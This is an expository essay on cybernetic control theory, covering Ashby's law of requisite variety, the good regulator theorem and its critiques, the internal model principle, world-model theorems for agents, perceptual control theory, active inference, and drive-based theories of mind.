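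No regulator with three responses can do better in this example. Under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, a condition that *An Introduction to Cybernetics* states. A given outcome can therefore come from at most one disturbance per response, or three disturbances in all, so the nine disturbances must produce at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes.

Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measured it by its logarithm. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is a choice between two possibilities. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, the law of requisite variety is

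V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety." Nine disturbances have a variety of log₂ 9 = 3.170 bits, and three responses have log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. At least 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits of variety therefore remain in the outcomes, which again means at least three outcomes.

The law gives a minimum number of outcomes, which a regulator may be unable to reach. The book's own table also has nine disturbances and three responses, but the best possible play leaves five outcomes. Two of the disturbances lead only to outcomes that no other disturbance can produce, so each adds one outcome, and the other seven together add at least three more.

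Having many responses is also useless unless they match the disturbances. A fencer may know twenty parries, but with his eyes shut he can't choose the right one. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* covers this with a second version of the law, in terms of entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

E is the outcome here, and H_D(R) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. If the regulator picks its responses at random, H_D(R) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances. If the disturbance fully determines the response, H_D(R) is zero and the regulator gets the full benefit of its variety. The book concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. (Conant and Ashby (1970) later argued for a stronger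 requirement, that the best and simplest regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.)

The law becomes weaker when different disturbances can produce the same outcome under one response. Suppose thick walls reduce the nine disturbances to three effects: the first three warm the room by 1 degree, the next three by 2 and the last three by 3. Three responses that cool it by 0, 1 and 2 degrees then leave a single outcome. If an outcome can occur up to k times under one response, the law becomes V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R, and with k = 3 the minimum in this example is zero bits. A tortoise's shell similarly turns many different blows into much the same negligible effect. The web page *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and subtracts a constant K for it. It also says that a regulator needs at least as many counteractions as there are disturbances to block their effect completely,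 which is true only without buffering.

The requirement also drops if several outcomes are equally acceptable. An organism, for example, only needs its temperature to stay within limits. If being 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm is harmless, the regulator with three responses succeeds against all nine disturbances. Under the original condition, a regulator facing D disturbances with m acceptable outcomes needs at least D/m responses.

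*An Introduction to Cybernetics* says that the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes. The law is therefore certain, but someone has to specify the table before applying it. A household thermostat that only switches its heater on and off has two responses at any moment and faces any number of outside temperatures. It can still regulate the room because a band of room temperatures is acceptable, and because over ten steps it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of on and off. Anyone who says that a system lacks the requisite variety must therefore state the disturbances, outcomes and time period they are considering.

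### Intelligence as appropriate selection

In the 1956 paper Ashby applied the same way of counting to intelligence. He set aside the question of its "real" nature and took the power of appropriate selection as a working criterion. His argument starts from how easy it is to produce answers. A short trigonometric equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. By his calculation, the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, produce that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they produce false equations just as readily. By Ashby's criterion, a child who doodles symbols becomes a mathematician by ceasing to write the wrong ones.

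The amount of selection depends on the number of alternatives. In one of Ashby's examples, a man who knows two plumbers decides to call one of them, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby used this example to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. A designer can make a small selection that starts a larger one, just as a gardener picks a sieve and the sieve separates out the stones. The homeostat is his working example. He supplied its settings at random, and the machine determined which of them would stay.

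The secretary's 15.6 bits should raise a doubt, however, because finding a name in an alphabetical list takes very little intelligence. A lookup table could list a million situations and give the correct response to each, out of 1,024 possible ones. Each response would be an appropriate 10-bit selection. The table would have all the variety the law requires, but it would learn nothing. If someone reversed the wires that carry its responses, it would keep giving the same ones, like the automatic pilot with its ailerons reversed.

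Ashby's distinction between the designer's selection and the machine's gives a partial defence. Whoever filled in the table made a million selections of 10 bits each, and the table only repeats them. If we count only the selection a system adds after its designer has finished, the table scores zero and the homeostat scores above zero. But this criterion is stricter than appropriate selection, because it requires knowing how the system got its responses.

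Watching for adaptation doesn't settle the matter either. A bigger table could have a row for every possible history, including those in which the wires were reversed, and give a reply that suits each one. An observer would see the system make mistakes after the reversal and then correct them, although no entry in the table ever changed. With ten possible observations at each step, such a table needs 10²⁰ rows to cover twenty steps, so nobody could build it. But a much more compact system can also combine fixed rules with a growing record of the past, as a language model does during a conversation. Whether that counts as adaptation in Ashby's sense depends on whether the record is treated as part of what changes.

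## Whether successful control requires a model

A lookup table could respond correctly to a million situations without containing anything most people would call a model of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, claimed that a good regulator needs such a model. Engineers already built models of air traffic or of the flow of money between banks before trying to control them, but regarded this as one method among several. Conant and Ashby believed they had proved it necessary. They concluded that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

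### The theorem of 1970

The theorem concerns three variables: the system's state S, the regulator's response R, and the outcome Z that the two produce. When a hunter fires at a pheasant, S is the movement of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is the result of the shot.

One could call a regulator successful if the outcome falls in a set of good outcomes, or if it stays close to a target on some scale. Conant and Ashby considered both and chose a third criterion, that the entropy of the outcome, its average uncertainty, is as low as possible:

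H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z))

Entropy, unlike distance from a target, also works for outcomes that we can sort into categories but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

The proof assumes that each state has a fixed probability and that the regulator can respond differently to each one. These assumptions best suit a regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance directly. Conant and Ashby's example is a cow standing in a stream of ice-cold air. A thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the skin has already signalled the cold. They thought regulation by error was inferior because some error has to occur before correction starts, but they held that the theorem covers it too.

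Suppose S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, R can also be 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is

Z = (S + R) mod 3

which is the remainder after dividing S + R by 3. If the regulator always responds with 0, the three outcomes are equally likely and the entropy is 1.585 bits. If it responds to states 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 2 and 1, the outcome is always 0 and so is the entropy.

The main step of the proof is to show that an optimal regulator never uses two responses to the same state if they lead to different outcomes. Suppose the regulator always gets outcome 0 in states 0 and 1, but in state 2 it tosses a coin between response 1, which gives outcome 0, and response 2, which gives outcome 1. Outcome 0 then has a probability of 5/6 and outcome 1 a probability of 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, and the regulator can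 do this by always using response 1 in state 2, which brings the entropy to zero. The same kind of change improves any regulator that mixes outcomes within one state, so no such regulator is optimal.

The regulator's choice of response can still be partly random. Suppose we add a response 3 that has the same effect as response 0. A regulator could toss a coin between the two without changing any outcome. Conant and Ashby called this unnecessary complexity and kept only one response for each state. This gives their theorem that in the simplest optimal regulator, the response is a function of the system's state. They counted this function as a model because the regulator's actions are then the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

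### Why the title claims more than the proof

In the example with the sum, "model" is a defensible word. Each state has its own response, so anyone who sees response 2 can infer state 1. But suppose the outcome depends on a product instead:

Z = (S × R) mod 3

Response 0 now gives outcome 0 in every state. A regulator that always responds with 0 is optimal, although it needs no sensor and its responses carry no information about S. It still counts as a model under the theorem, because a constant is a function of the state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and argues that the theorem establishes only that the regulator's responses are deterministic.

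The word "every" is also wrong. Conant and Ashby themselves concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are more complex than necessary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repeat this criticism in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* and credit earlier blog posts by the mathematician John Baez and by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents.

"Good" is misleading too, because low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable. In the example with the sum, responding to states 0, 1 and 2 with 2, 1 and 0 always gives outcome 2. This regulator is optimal under the theorem even if outcome 2 is a frozen room.

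Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They even remarked that one could seemingly make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. The definition they chose leaves out prediction, which is what people usually want a model for. A function from S to R contains nothing about which state comes next, or about what would have happened under a different response. A brain made only of fixed reflexes would satisfy the theorem, so the conclusion about the brain doesn't follow.

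In Wentworth's proposed repair, the regulator first receives data about the system and keeps a record. Later it learns which task it must perform, and it has to choose a response using only the record and the task. Suppose a regulator sees S in the morning, writes a note, and learns in the evening whether the outcome will depend on the sum or the product. If it knew it would face the product, it could leave the note blank and respond with 0. Since it may face the sum, the note must distinguish all three states.

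The repair also requires the record to be as small as possible. This makes it an information bottleneck that keeps only what some later task might need. For example, the note would leave out the time of day if no task depended on it.

Often the data only make some states more likely than others. In that case, whenever two sets of data leave different probabilities for S, at least one possible task must have a different best response for each. Such a task could be a bet worth taking only if the chance of state 0 is above 65%. Under these conditions, the smallest adequate record is equivalent to the probabilities of the states given the data, though it may encode them in any form.

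This version applies more naturally to a neural network, where the training examples are the data, the weights are the record, and each new input sets a task. If the inputs are varied enough, the weights must retain all the information from the examples that is needed to respond to those inputs. However, the argument assumes that the responses are the best possible and the record is the smallest possible, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee either.

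### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Its simplest case is the heated room whose controller also responds to accumulated error.

Once that room reaches 20 degrees, the accumulated sum stays constant and supplies all the heat. The disturbance, a constant outside temperature, behaves in the same way. If d is the disturbance, s the sum and e the error, then

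d(t+1) = d(t) and s(t+1) = s(t) + e(t)

and when e is zero, the two rules are the same. The controller therefore contains a small system that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. Engineers call it an integrator.

The same controller fails against a kind of disturbance it does not match. Suppose the outside temperature falls by half a degree every step. The heat needed to hold the room steady then rises by 0.05 units per step. The controller multiplies the sum of past errors by 0.1, so its heat rises that fast only if the error stays at 0.5, and the room remains at 19.5 degrees. Removing this error requires a second integrator that accumulates the output of the first. To cancel a regular daily swing in temperature, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of one day. In general, Francis and Wonham's principle requires the controller to contain a copy of the process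 that generates the disturbances and the changes in the reference value.

The original theorem assumes that the system and the process behind the disturbance are linear with fixed coefficients, that the disturbance doesn't die away by itself, and that the loop is stable. It also requires the error to go exactly to zero, even if the coefficients of the controlled system change slightly. Without the requirement to tolerate such changes, the conclusion would be false, because a controller that calculates the leak exactly needs no integrator. A purely proportional thermostat doesn't need an internal model either, because it never brings its error to zero.

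Even when the principle applies, the model it requires can be very small. The integrator reproduces only one feature of the disturbance, that the outside temperature stays constant. It has no model of the room, and it works for a range of leak rates because it contains no estimate of the leak rate.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Researchers in artificial life, who study simple simulated creatures and robots, have produced many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. To get a theorem that also covers these agents, Virgo and colleagues gave up the idea that having a model is a property of the agent alone.

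One account treats the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A "regulating set" is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

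Suppose a thermostat can only switch its heater on or off. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when it reads 21 degrees or more, turns it on at 19 or less, and leaves it as it is at 20. The observer wants the room between 19 and 21 degrees.

If the room starts at 21 with the heater off, its temperature goes to 20, 19, 20 and 21, and then the cycle repeats. The regulating set therefore has four members: off at 21, off at 20, on at 19 and on at 20. On at 21 is in the good set but not the regulating set, because the room would reach 22 next.

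The observer can now ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. In the regulating set, the heater is on only at 19 or 20 degrees, so the observer interprets "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. "Off" likewise means 20 or 21. These beliefs update sensibly. If the heater is on, one more degree makes the room 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21 or more, only 21 is left, and the switch moves to "off", which includes 21. If it doesn't, only 20 is left, and the switch stays at "on", which includes 20. ("On" also allows 19, which the thermostat could have ruled out, but the definition lets an agent forget.)

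Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can ascribe to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the agent is meeting its goal. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The agent need not be optimal or observe its whole environment, and it may be regulating its own internal state, as an animal does with its body temperature.

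The theorem is so general that it also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has one internal state, so the observer can ascribe only one, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers must start by building a model.

The difficult question, left for further work, is how far an agent is from the doorstop. The thermostat is quite close, with two overlapping beliefs. The rule that the room warms by 1 degree per step is part of the observer's description, and nothing inside the thermostat represents it.

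### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that loops of perception and action can produce intelligent behaviour without explicit internal representations. Richens and colleagues set out to show that an agent cannot achieve a wide enough range of goals without them.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state in full. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an estimate of all these transition probabilities with limited error, which is enough to simulate the environment.

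The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and outputs one action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine through a series of actions, each with the right result, or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

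The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its competence must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

Here δ is the failure rate. If the best possible robot succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes the bound holds for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

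#### How the proof works

Suppose a push opens a sticking door with probability 0.35, and we want to recover that number from a robot's choices. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press the right button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The robot closes the door after each opening. The first button it presses shows which alternative it is pursuing.

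The chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 26%, and the chance of at most three is 51%. The best possible robot therefore presses the right-hand button when k is 0, 1 or 2, and the left-hand button when k is 3 or more. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3 for the door's chance of opening. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at 35, and the estimate is 0.35. We can work this out from the robot's first action for each goal, without seeing the door.

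If the robot has a failure rate of 0.2, it may choose the less likely alternative as long as its chance is at least 80% of the other's. At k = 3 the chances are 51% and 49%, so either button is acceptable. At k = 2 and k = 4 the chances are roughly 25% and 75%, so the robot must choose the more likely alternative. The switch therefore comes at k = 3 or k = 4, and the estimate is 0.3 or 0.4.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole world model. If p is a true transition probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

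|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, because each push adds two subgoals and the button adds one. With p = 0.35 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.17 at depth 21 and 0.053 at depth 201. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it meets the bound for deep enough goals.

The model can miss rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability, so an agent could satisfy the regret bound while treating the transition as impossible.

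The theorem also does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose a robot needs one of two doors to open on its next push. It has to know which door is more likely to open, but its choice is the same whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 40% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can derive useful limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal.

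They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recorded random behaviour, and longer recordings made them competent at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound. Even so, the recovered model's average error was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a model, though the environment was very small.

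#### What kind of competence requires the model

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between any two alternatives by tossing a coin, so we would learn nothing from its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original goals combine many sequences, since three openings in ten pushes can occur in 120 orders. He needs only two sequences at a time, such as "the door opens on the next push" and "the door stays shut for the next three pushes". With p = 0.35, their chances are 35% and 27%, so the best possible robot picks the opening. If the alternative is only two failures, which have a 42% chance, it picks the failures. These two choices show that p is between 0.318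 and 0.382.

The theorem also extends to partial observability, where the agent doesn't fully see the current state, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need the transition probabilities at all. The goals also have no time limit, so the agent can eventually reach the right state by moving at random. He notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

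His explanation also shows that the theorem depends on goals that test only whether an agent can judge which of two events is more likely. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and still be optimal for these goals. An agent that makes this judgment reliably for every transition must have information about the probabilities, almost by definition. The result is correct, but the term "goal-directed" makes it seem more surprising than it is.

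A thermostat with an integrator can reach any temperature on its dial without an estimate of the leak rate, as long as the heater is strong enough, so it achieves many goals without a world model. But it could not choose between "the room reaches 20 within an hour" and "the room is still below 20 after an hour", because that choice depends on the leak rate. Brooks's position is therefore right for agents that only have to reach and hold many different states, but not for agents that must also choose well between uncertain courses of action.

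Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table with the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. One could recover the probability of 0.35 from its entries, although no entry contains that number and looking up an action doesn't involve calculating with it.

### Four senses of "model"

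These results define a model in four different ways, though they are sometimes cited together as if they supported a single conclusion. The differences matter when the controller is a neural network.

| Result | What counts as a model | When it must exist | What it implies for a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem (1970) | A function from the system's states to the regulator's responses | The regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome and has no unnecessary randomness | Very little: a network that ignores its input also qualifies |
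| Internal model principle (1976) | A part of the controller that generates the same kind of signal as the disturbance | The error goes exactly to zero, even after small changes in the controlled system | The control loop needs a suitable memory, such as a running sum of errors |
| Good regulator theorem for embodied agents (2025) | Beliefs that an observer can ascribe and that update consistently | The system can stay within the good set indefinitely | Any network that regulates has such a model, but it may be as trivial as a doorstop's |
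| World-model theorem for general agents (2025) | Transition probabilities that one can recover from the agent's choices | The agent comes close enough to the best possible performance on a range of multi-step goals | The network's choices encode how its environment behaves, whether or not it plans with that information |

A network without memory can meet one definition of a model and fail another. Suppose the network receives only the current error in a room's temperature and outputs an amount of heat. Its output is a function of its input, so it easily meets the 1970 definition. But it always outputs the same amount of heat when the error is zero, so it can hold the room at exactly 20 degrees for only one outside temperature. If a programmer feeds the network's previous output back in as a second input, it can act as an integrator by adding a fraction of the current error to that output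 at each step. Its weights can stay fixed because the part of the internal model that changes is the output being fed back.

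## Theories that treat the whole mind as control loops

A loop that holds a room at exactly 20 degrees needs little more than a sensor, a reference value and a running sum of errors. William T. Powers, an American physicist and engineer, believed that many such loops, arranged in layers, could account for everything people do. He developed this idea, now called perceptual control theory, in the 1950s with the physicist Robert Clark and the psychologist Robert McFarland, and described it fully in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973).

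Powers argued that animals act to control what they perceive, reversing most psychologists' view that perception controls behavior. Cziko (2000), in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, illustrates this with a driver who keeps a car at 65 miles per hour. The driver's foot keeps moving to offset changes in hills and wind, and nobody could predict how much fuel the trip will take, but the speedometer reading hardly changes. In Powers's terms, the driver controls an input, the reading, and lets the output vary as much as necessary.

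### Why action mirrors the disturbance

Let p be the perceived quantity, a the effect of the action on it, d the effect of the disturbance, r the reference value and G the gain. Then

p = a + d and a = G(r − p)

Solving the two equations together gives

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G) and a = G(r − d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the reference value r is 0 and a disturbance d pushes by 10 units. With a gain G of 4, the perceived quantity p settles at 2 and the action a at −8. With a gain of 99, they settle at 0.1 and −9.9. As G grows, p approaches r and a approaches r − d. In this example, the action nearly cancels the disturbance at high gain, although the loop senses only p.

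A gain of 99 would have made the temperature of the heated room swing more and more widely. A loop that acts on accumulated error can avoid this and still correct slow disturbances, but not fast ones, as if its gain were very high.

### A tracking experiment

Powers wrote a computer program that lets people try this. A participant uses a mouse to keep a short line, the cursor, level with two target lines for about 30 seconds. The program also moves the cursor by a changing amount, the disturbance, which it never displays. In one run that Cziko reports, the position of the hand mirrored the disturbance almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.996, while its correlation with the cursor was only 0.179.

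The second figure could arise even if what the participant sees directly causes what he does, though Cziko takes it as strong evidence against this. In Powers's own model of this task, the only input is the cursor's distance from the target, and the hand moves at a speed proportional to it. While the disturbance drifts upwards, the cursor sits slightly above the target and the hand moves down. When the disturbance turns back, the cursor sits slightly below the target and the hand returns through the same positions. Each hand position therefore occurs with the cursor on both sides of the target, so the correlation is close to zero even though the sight of the cursor causes every movement.

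Cziko also adjusted the model to match a run of his own, and the two correlated at 0.986. He points out that correlations above 0.7 are rare in the behavioural sciences. But any person or model that succeeds at this task has to cancel the disturbance. If two hands each correlate with the same disturbance at −0.996, the correlation between them cannot be lower than 0.984, however differently they work. Comparing the small errors that the person and the model fail to remove would be a better test.

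The experiment does rule out the idea that the participant was responding to the disturbance itself, since he never saw it.

### The test for the controlled variable

Powers proposed a test for finding out what someone is controlling. The experimenter guesses the variable, disturbs it gently, and works out how far it would move if the person did nothing. The guess is wrong if the variable moves that far, but remains plausible if the person's actions cancel most of the disturbance.

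A version of the tracking program automates this. It shows three cursors that all follow the mouse, each with its own hidden disturbance. The participant secretly picks one to hold still. The other two move with the hand, so they typically correlate with it at 0.7 to 0.9. The controlled cursor correlates at about 0.1, which is how the program identifies it.

Outside the laboratory, a single disturbance rarely shows what a person is controlling. If Mr Smith refuses a lift while walking down the street, he may be out for exercise, or he may dislike getting into cars with strangers. Powers's coin game shows how hard it can be to tell. A participant arranges four coins and writes down the pattern she means to keep. The experimenter then moves the coins, and she corrects any move that spoils the pattern. If the coins form a square, she may be keeping a square, or only keeping one particular coin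 nearest to her. Sliding the whole square sideways disturbs neither pattern, while turning it round disturbs only the second. Before announcing a guess, the experimenter must make three moves that should provoke a correction and three that should not.

A marble in a bowl also resists a push, so it helps to check whether the system has to sense the variable. In another demonstration, two people hold the ends of two rubber bands knotted together, and one keeps the knot over a coin while the other pulls. The first person can still do this when the puller's hand is hidden, but should fail when the knot is hidden. Hiding things would not affect the marble, which rolls without sensing its position.

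The same check matters for fast movements, which many researchers consider open-loop, as a snake's strike is. Cziko ties an elastic band to someone's wrist and tugs it during a throw. The tug disturbs the throw much less than expected, and he infers that feedback corrects the arm's movement as it happens. Some correction may well occur, but a tensed arm is also stiff, which reduces the effect of a tug without any feedback.

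### Loops that set the goals of other loops

Powers proposed that a higher loop sets a driver's reference value. If the driver expects to arrive late, the loop that controls arrival time raises the reference speed from 65 to 70. The speed loop then sets a new position for the foot, and loops below that adjust the muscles. Each loop specifies what the one below should perceive, but not how to achieve it. Powers suggested eleven levels for humans, beginning with the intensity of sensations.

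Fever is good evidence that reference values can change. A patient whose temperature is already above normal may shiver and ask for blankets because the body's reference temperature has risen. A simpler demonstration gives evidence for layers. A person holds an arm straight out and is told to drop it as soon as the experimenter pushes down on it. For a fraction of a second the arm resists the push, even though the person intends to lower it. We would expect this if a fast lower loop holds the arm in position until a slower one changes its reference value. The result supports two layers in this task, but it doesn't show that all behavior involves eleven.

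Powers also built a simulated arm that uses seven control loops to follow a moving target. Three loops each compare the fingertip's position with the target's in one direction, and each sends its output as a reference value to another loop that controls the angle of a joint. The seventh loop keeps the robot facing the target. The arm never calculates the joint angles from the target's position, as a conventional robot would. The simulation shows that this arrangement can follow a moving target, though people may do it differently.

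Powers's account of learning, which he called reorganisation, resembles Ashby's ultrastability. Connections in the hierarchy change at random as long as vital quantities differ from their inherited reference values. A later version copies the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight while conditions improve and tumbles into a random new direction when they get worse. Similarly, a change in the loops continues in the same direction as long as the error shrinks. This is an advantage over the homeostat because the method can build on partial improvements.

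In the foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), the psychologist Richard Marken claims that control theory can model all behaviour, "from tensing muscles to writing poems". The algebra of the high-gain loop cannot establish this, because it applies only to systems that fit the equations, and only experiments can show that a driver, let alone a poet, fits them. The claim is also hard to refute, because one can always name some variable that a poem brings closer to a reference value. Powers's test is the best reply to this problem because it makes each particular guess refutable, but few people have applied it to poets.

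### Active inference

Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, reached a related view from a different starting point. In his theory, active inference, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. It can reduce a prediction error by revising its beliefs or by acting so that what it senses matches the prediction. The theory treats preferences as expected observations, so a liking for warmth becomes an expectation of feeling warm.

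A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a system expects a room to be at 20 degrees. Let y be the thermometer reading, m the system's belief about the temperature, and b its confidence in the expectation, relative to its confidence in the thermometer. The system keeps the following quantity as small as it can:

F = ½(y − m)² + ½b(m − 20)²

This is a special case of what Friston calls free energy, with the constants left out. For a given reading y, the best belief is m = (y + 20b)/(1 + b). If the reading is 16 and b is 1/9, the belief is 16.4, which is close to the cold reading, and the remaining prediction error m − y is 0.4. If b is 9, the belief is 19.6 and the error is 3.6.

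If the heater's output rises at each step in proportion to the remaining error, the confident expectation pushes it up nine times as fast. In both cases the error is a fixed fraction of 20 − y, so this is the accumulated-error rule of the heated room, with the expected observation as the reference value. A thermostat stores the desired and measured temperatures separately, whereas this system heats the room because its estimate of the current temperature lies between the measured value and the expected one.

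To plan, an active inference system forecasts the observations that each plan would bring and favours the plans whose forecasts are closest to its preferred observations. It also favours plans that reduce uncertainty. This can explain why a hiker heading for a hut stops to read a map, although reading it brings the hiker no closer to the hut.

Parts of the theory are mathematical and hold whatever brains turn out to do. For example, free energy is never smaller than surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system's model gives to what it observes. A system that lowers its free energy therefore lowers an upper bound on its surprise. Other parts are empirical, such as the proposal that some neurons carry predictions and others carry prediction errors.

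Critics object that the theory can fit any behaviour. Suppose someone drinks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%. In a simple version of the theory where each choice has a guaranteed outcome, the person chooses each drink with the same probability that they "expect" to drink it. Expectations of 0.7 and 0.3 then fit the choices exactly, and one could fit any other split by changing the expectations.

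Friston accepts that the general principle cannot be refuted. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is used to derive particular theories that can be tested. If someone fixes the tea drinker's expectations in advance and predicts what she will do when the tea runs out, the prediction can be wrong. This is a fair defence of particular models. But a successful prediction supports the assumptions of that model, and it supports a rival theory just as well if the rival predicts the same thing.

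### A controller in every neuron

Dmitri Chklovskii, who leads a laboratory at the Flatiron Institute in New York, applies control theory to single cells. In the model neuron that McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, the cell combines its inputs and fires if they reach a threshold. In *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller*, a paper from Chklovskii's group, Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024) also account for feedback. A neuron's output affects other neurons and, through the muscles, the outside world, and some of these effects come back as input. The researchers propose that the neuron uses this feedback to steer its surroundings towards a desired state.

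Engineers usually estimate how the surroundings respond before designing a controller, for example by measuring a room's leak rate. "Direct data-driven" control skips that step and calculates the controller's response from a record of past inputs and outputs. Moore and colleagues argue that a neuron could do something similar.

The evidence for modeling neurons as feedback controllers is that the model reproduces several known facts about them. For example, a connection between two neurons often strengthens if its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if the signal arrives just after. In the talk abstract *Neurons as Feedback Controllers*, Chklovskii writes that explaining such observations validates the theory. That claim is too strong, because the observations were already known and other models also explain the timing rule. Applying Powers's test to one cell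 would be more convincing. A researcher would name a variable that the neuron should control, disturb it, and see whether the neuron's firing counteracts the disturbance.

Even a successful test would leave the whole brain unexplained. In the interview *Dmitri Chklovskii outlines how single neurons may act as their own optimal feedback controllers* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Chklovskii said he could not yet explain how to get from one level to the next. His group completed the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but he thinks this brought no real progress in understanding how the worm computes.

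### "The Mind in the Wheel"

*The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of posts by the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, revived the idea that the whole mind consists of control loops. The bloggers said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the project grew out of a book about obesity, after which they began to see thermostats and set points (reference values) everywhere.

Slime Mold Time Mold propose that each drive is a "governor", a loop that tracks one signal and votes on what to do. An emotion is a governor's error signal, and correcting the error produces happiness. Hunger and satiety are two governors with different set points, and a healthy person spends most of the time between them. In their example, a man who overeats to please researchers stops when the vote from satiety is as strong as the vote from his wish to please. People whose governors differ in strength have different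 personalities.

Slime Mold Time Mold reject theories that build a mind around "value". Putting on a heavy coat is a good idea in Saskatchewan in January and a bad one in an Arizona summer, so they think it makes no sense to give the action a value.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, agrees that innate drives exist and matter. In Byrnes (2025), *Re SMTM*, he argues that the bloggers have made one real mechanism into a theory of everything. In his account, stretch sensors in a full bladder trigger reflexes, a conscious feeling, a pull on attention, and a signal that makes the need unpleasant and relief pleasant. The brain treats this last signal as a reward and learns from it, and the person then uses everything they know about buildings to find a toilet. The governors therefore shape voluntary action by supplying rewards for the brain to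 learn from, not by voting on actions directly.

His reply about value is correct. Reinforcement learning assigns values to actions in particular situations, so putting on a coat can have a high value in the cold and a low one in the heat. A reward can also contain a set point. If the reward is −(T − 20)², where T is the room's temperature in degrees, an agent maximizes it by holding the room at 20 degrees.

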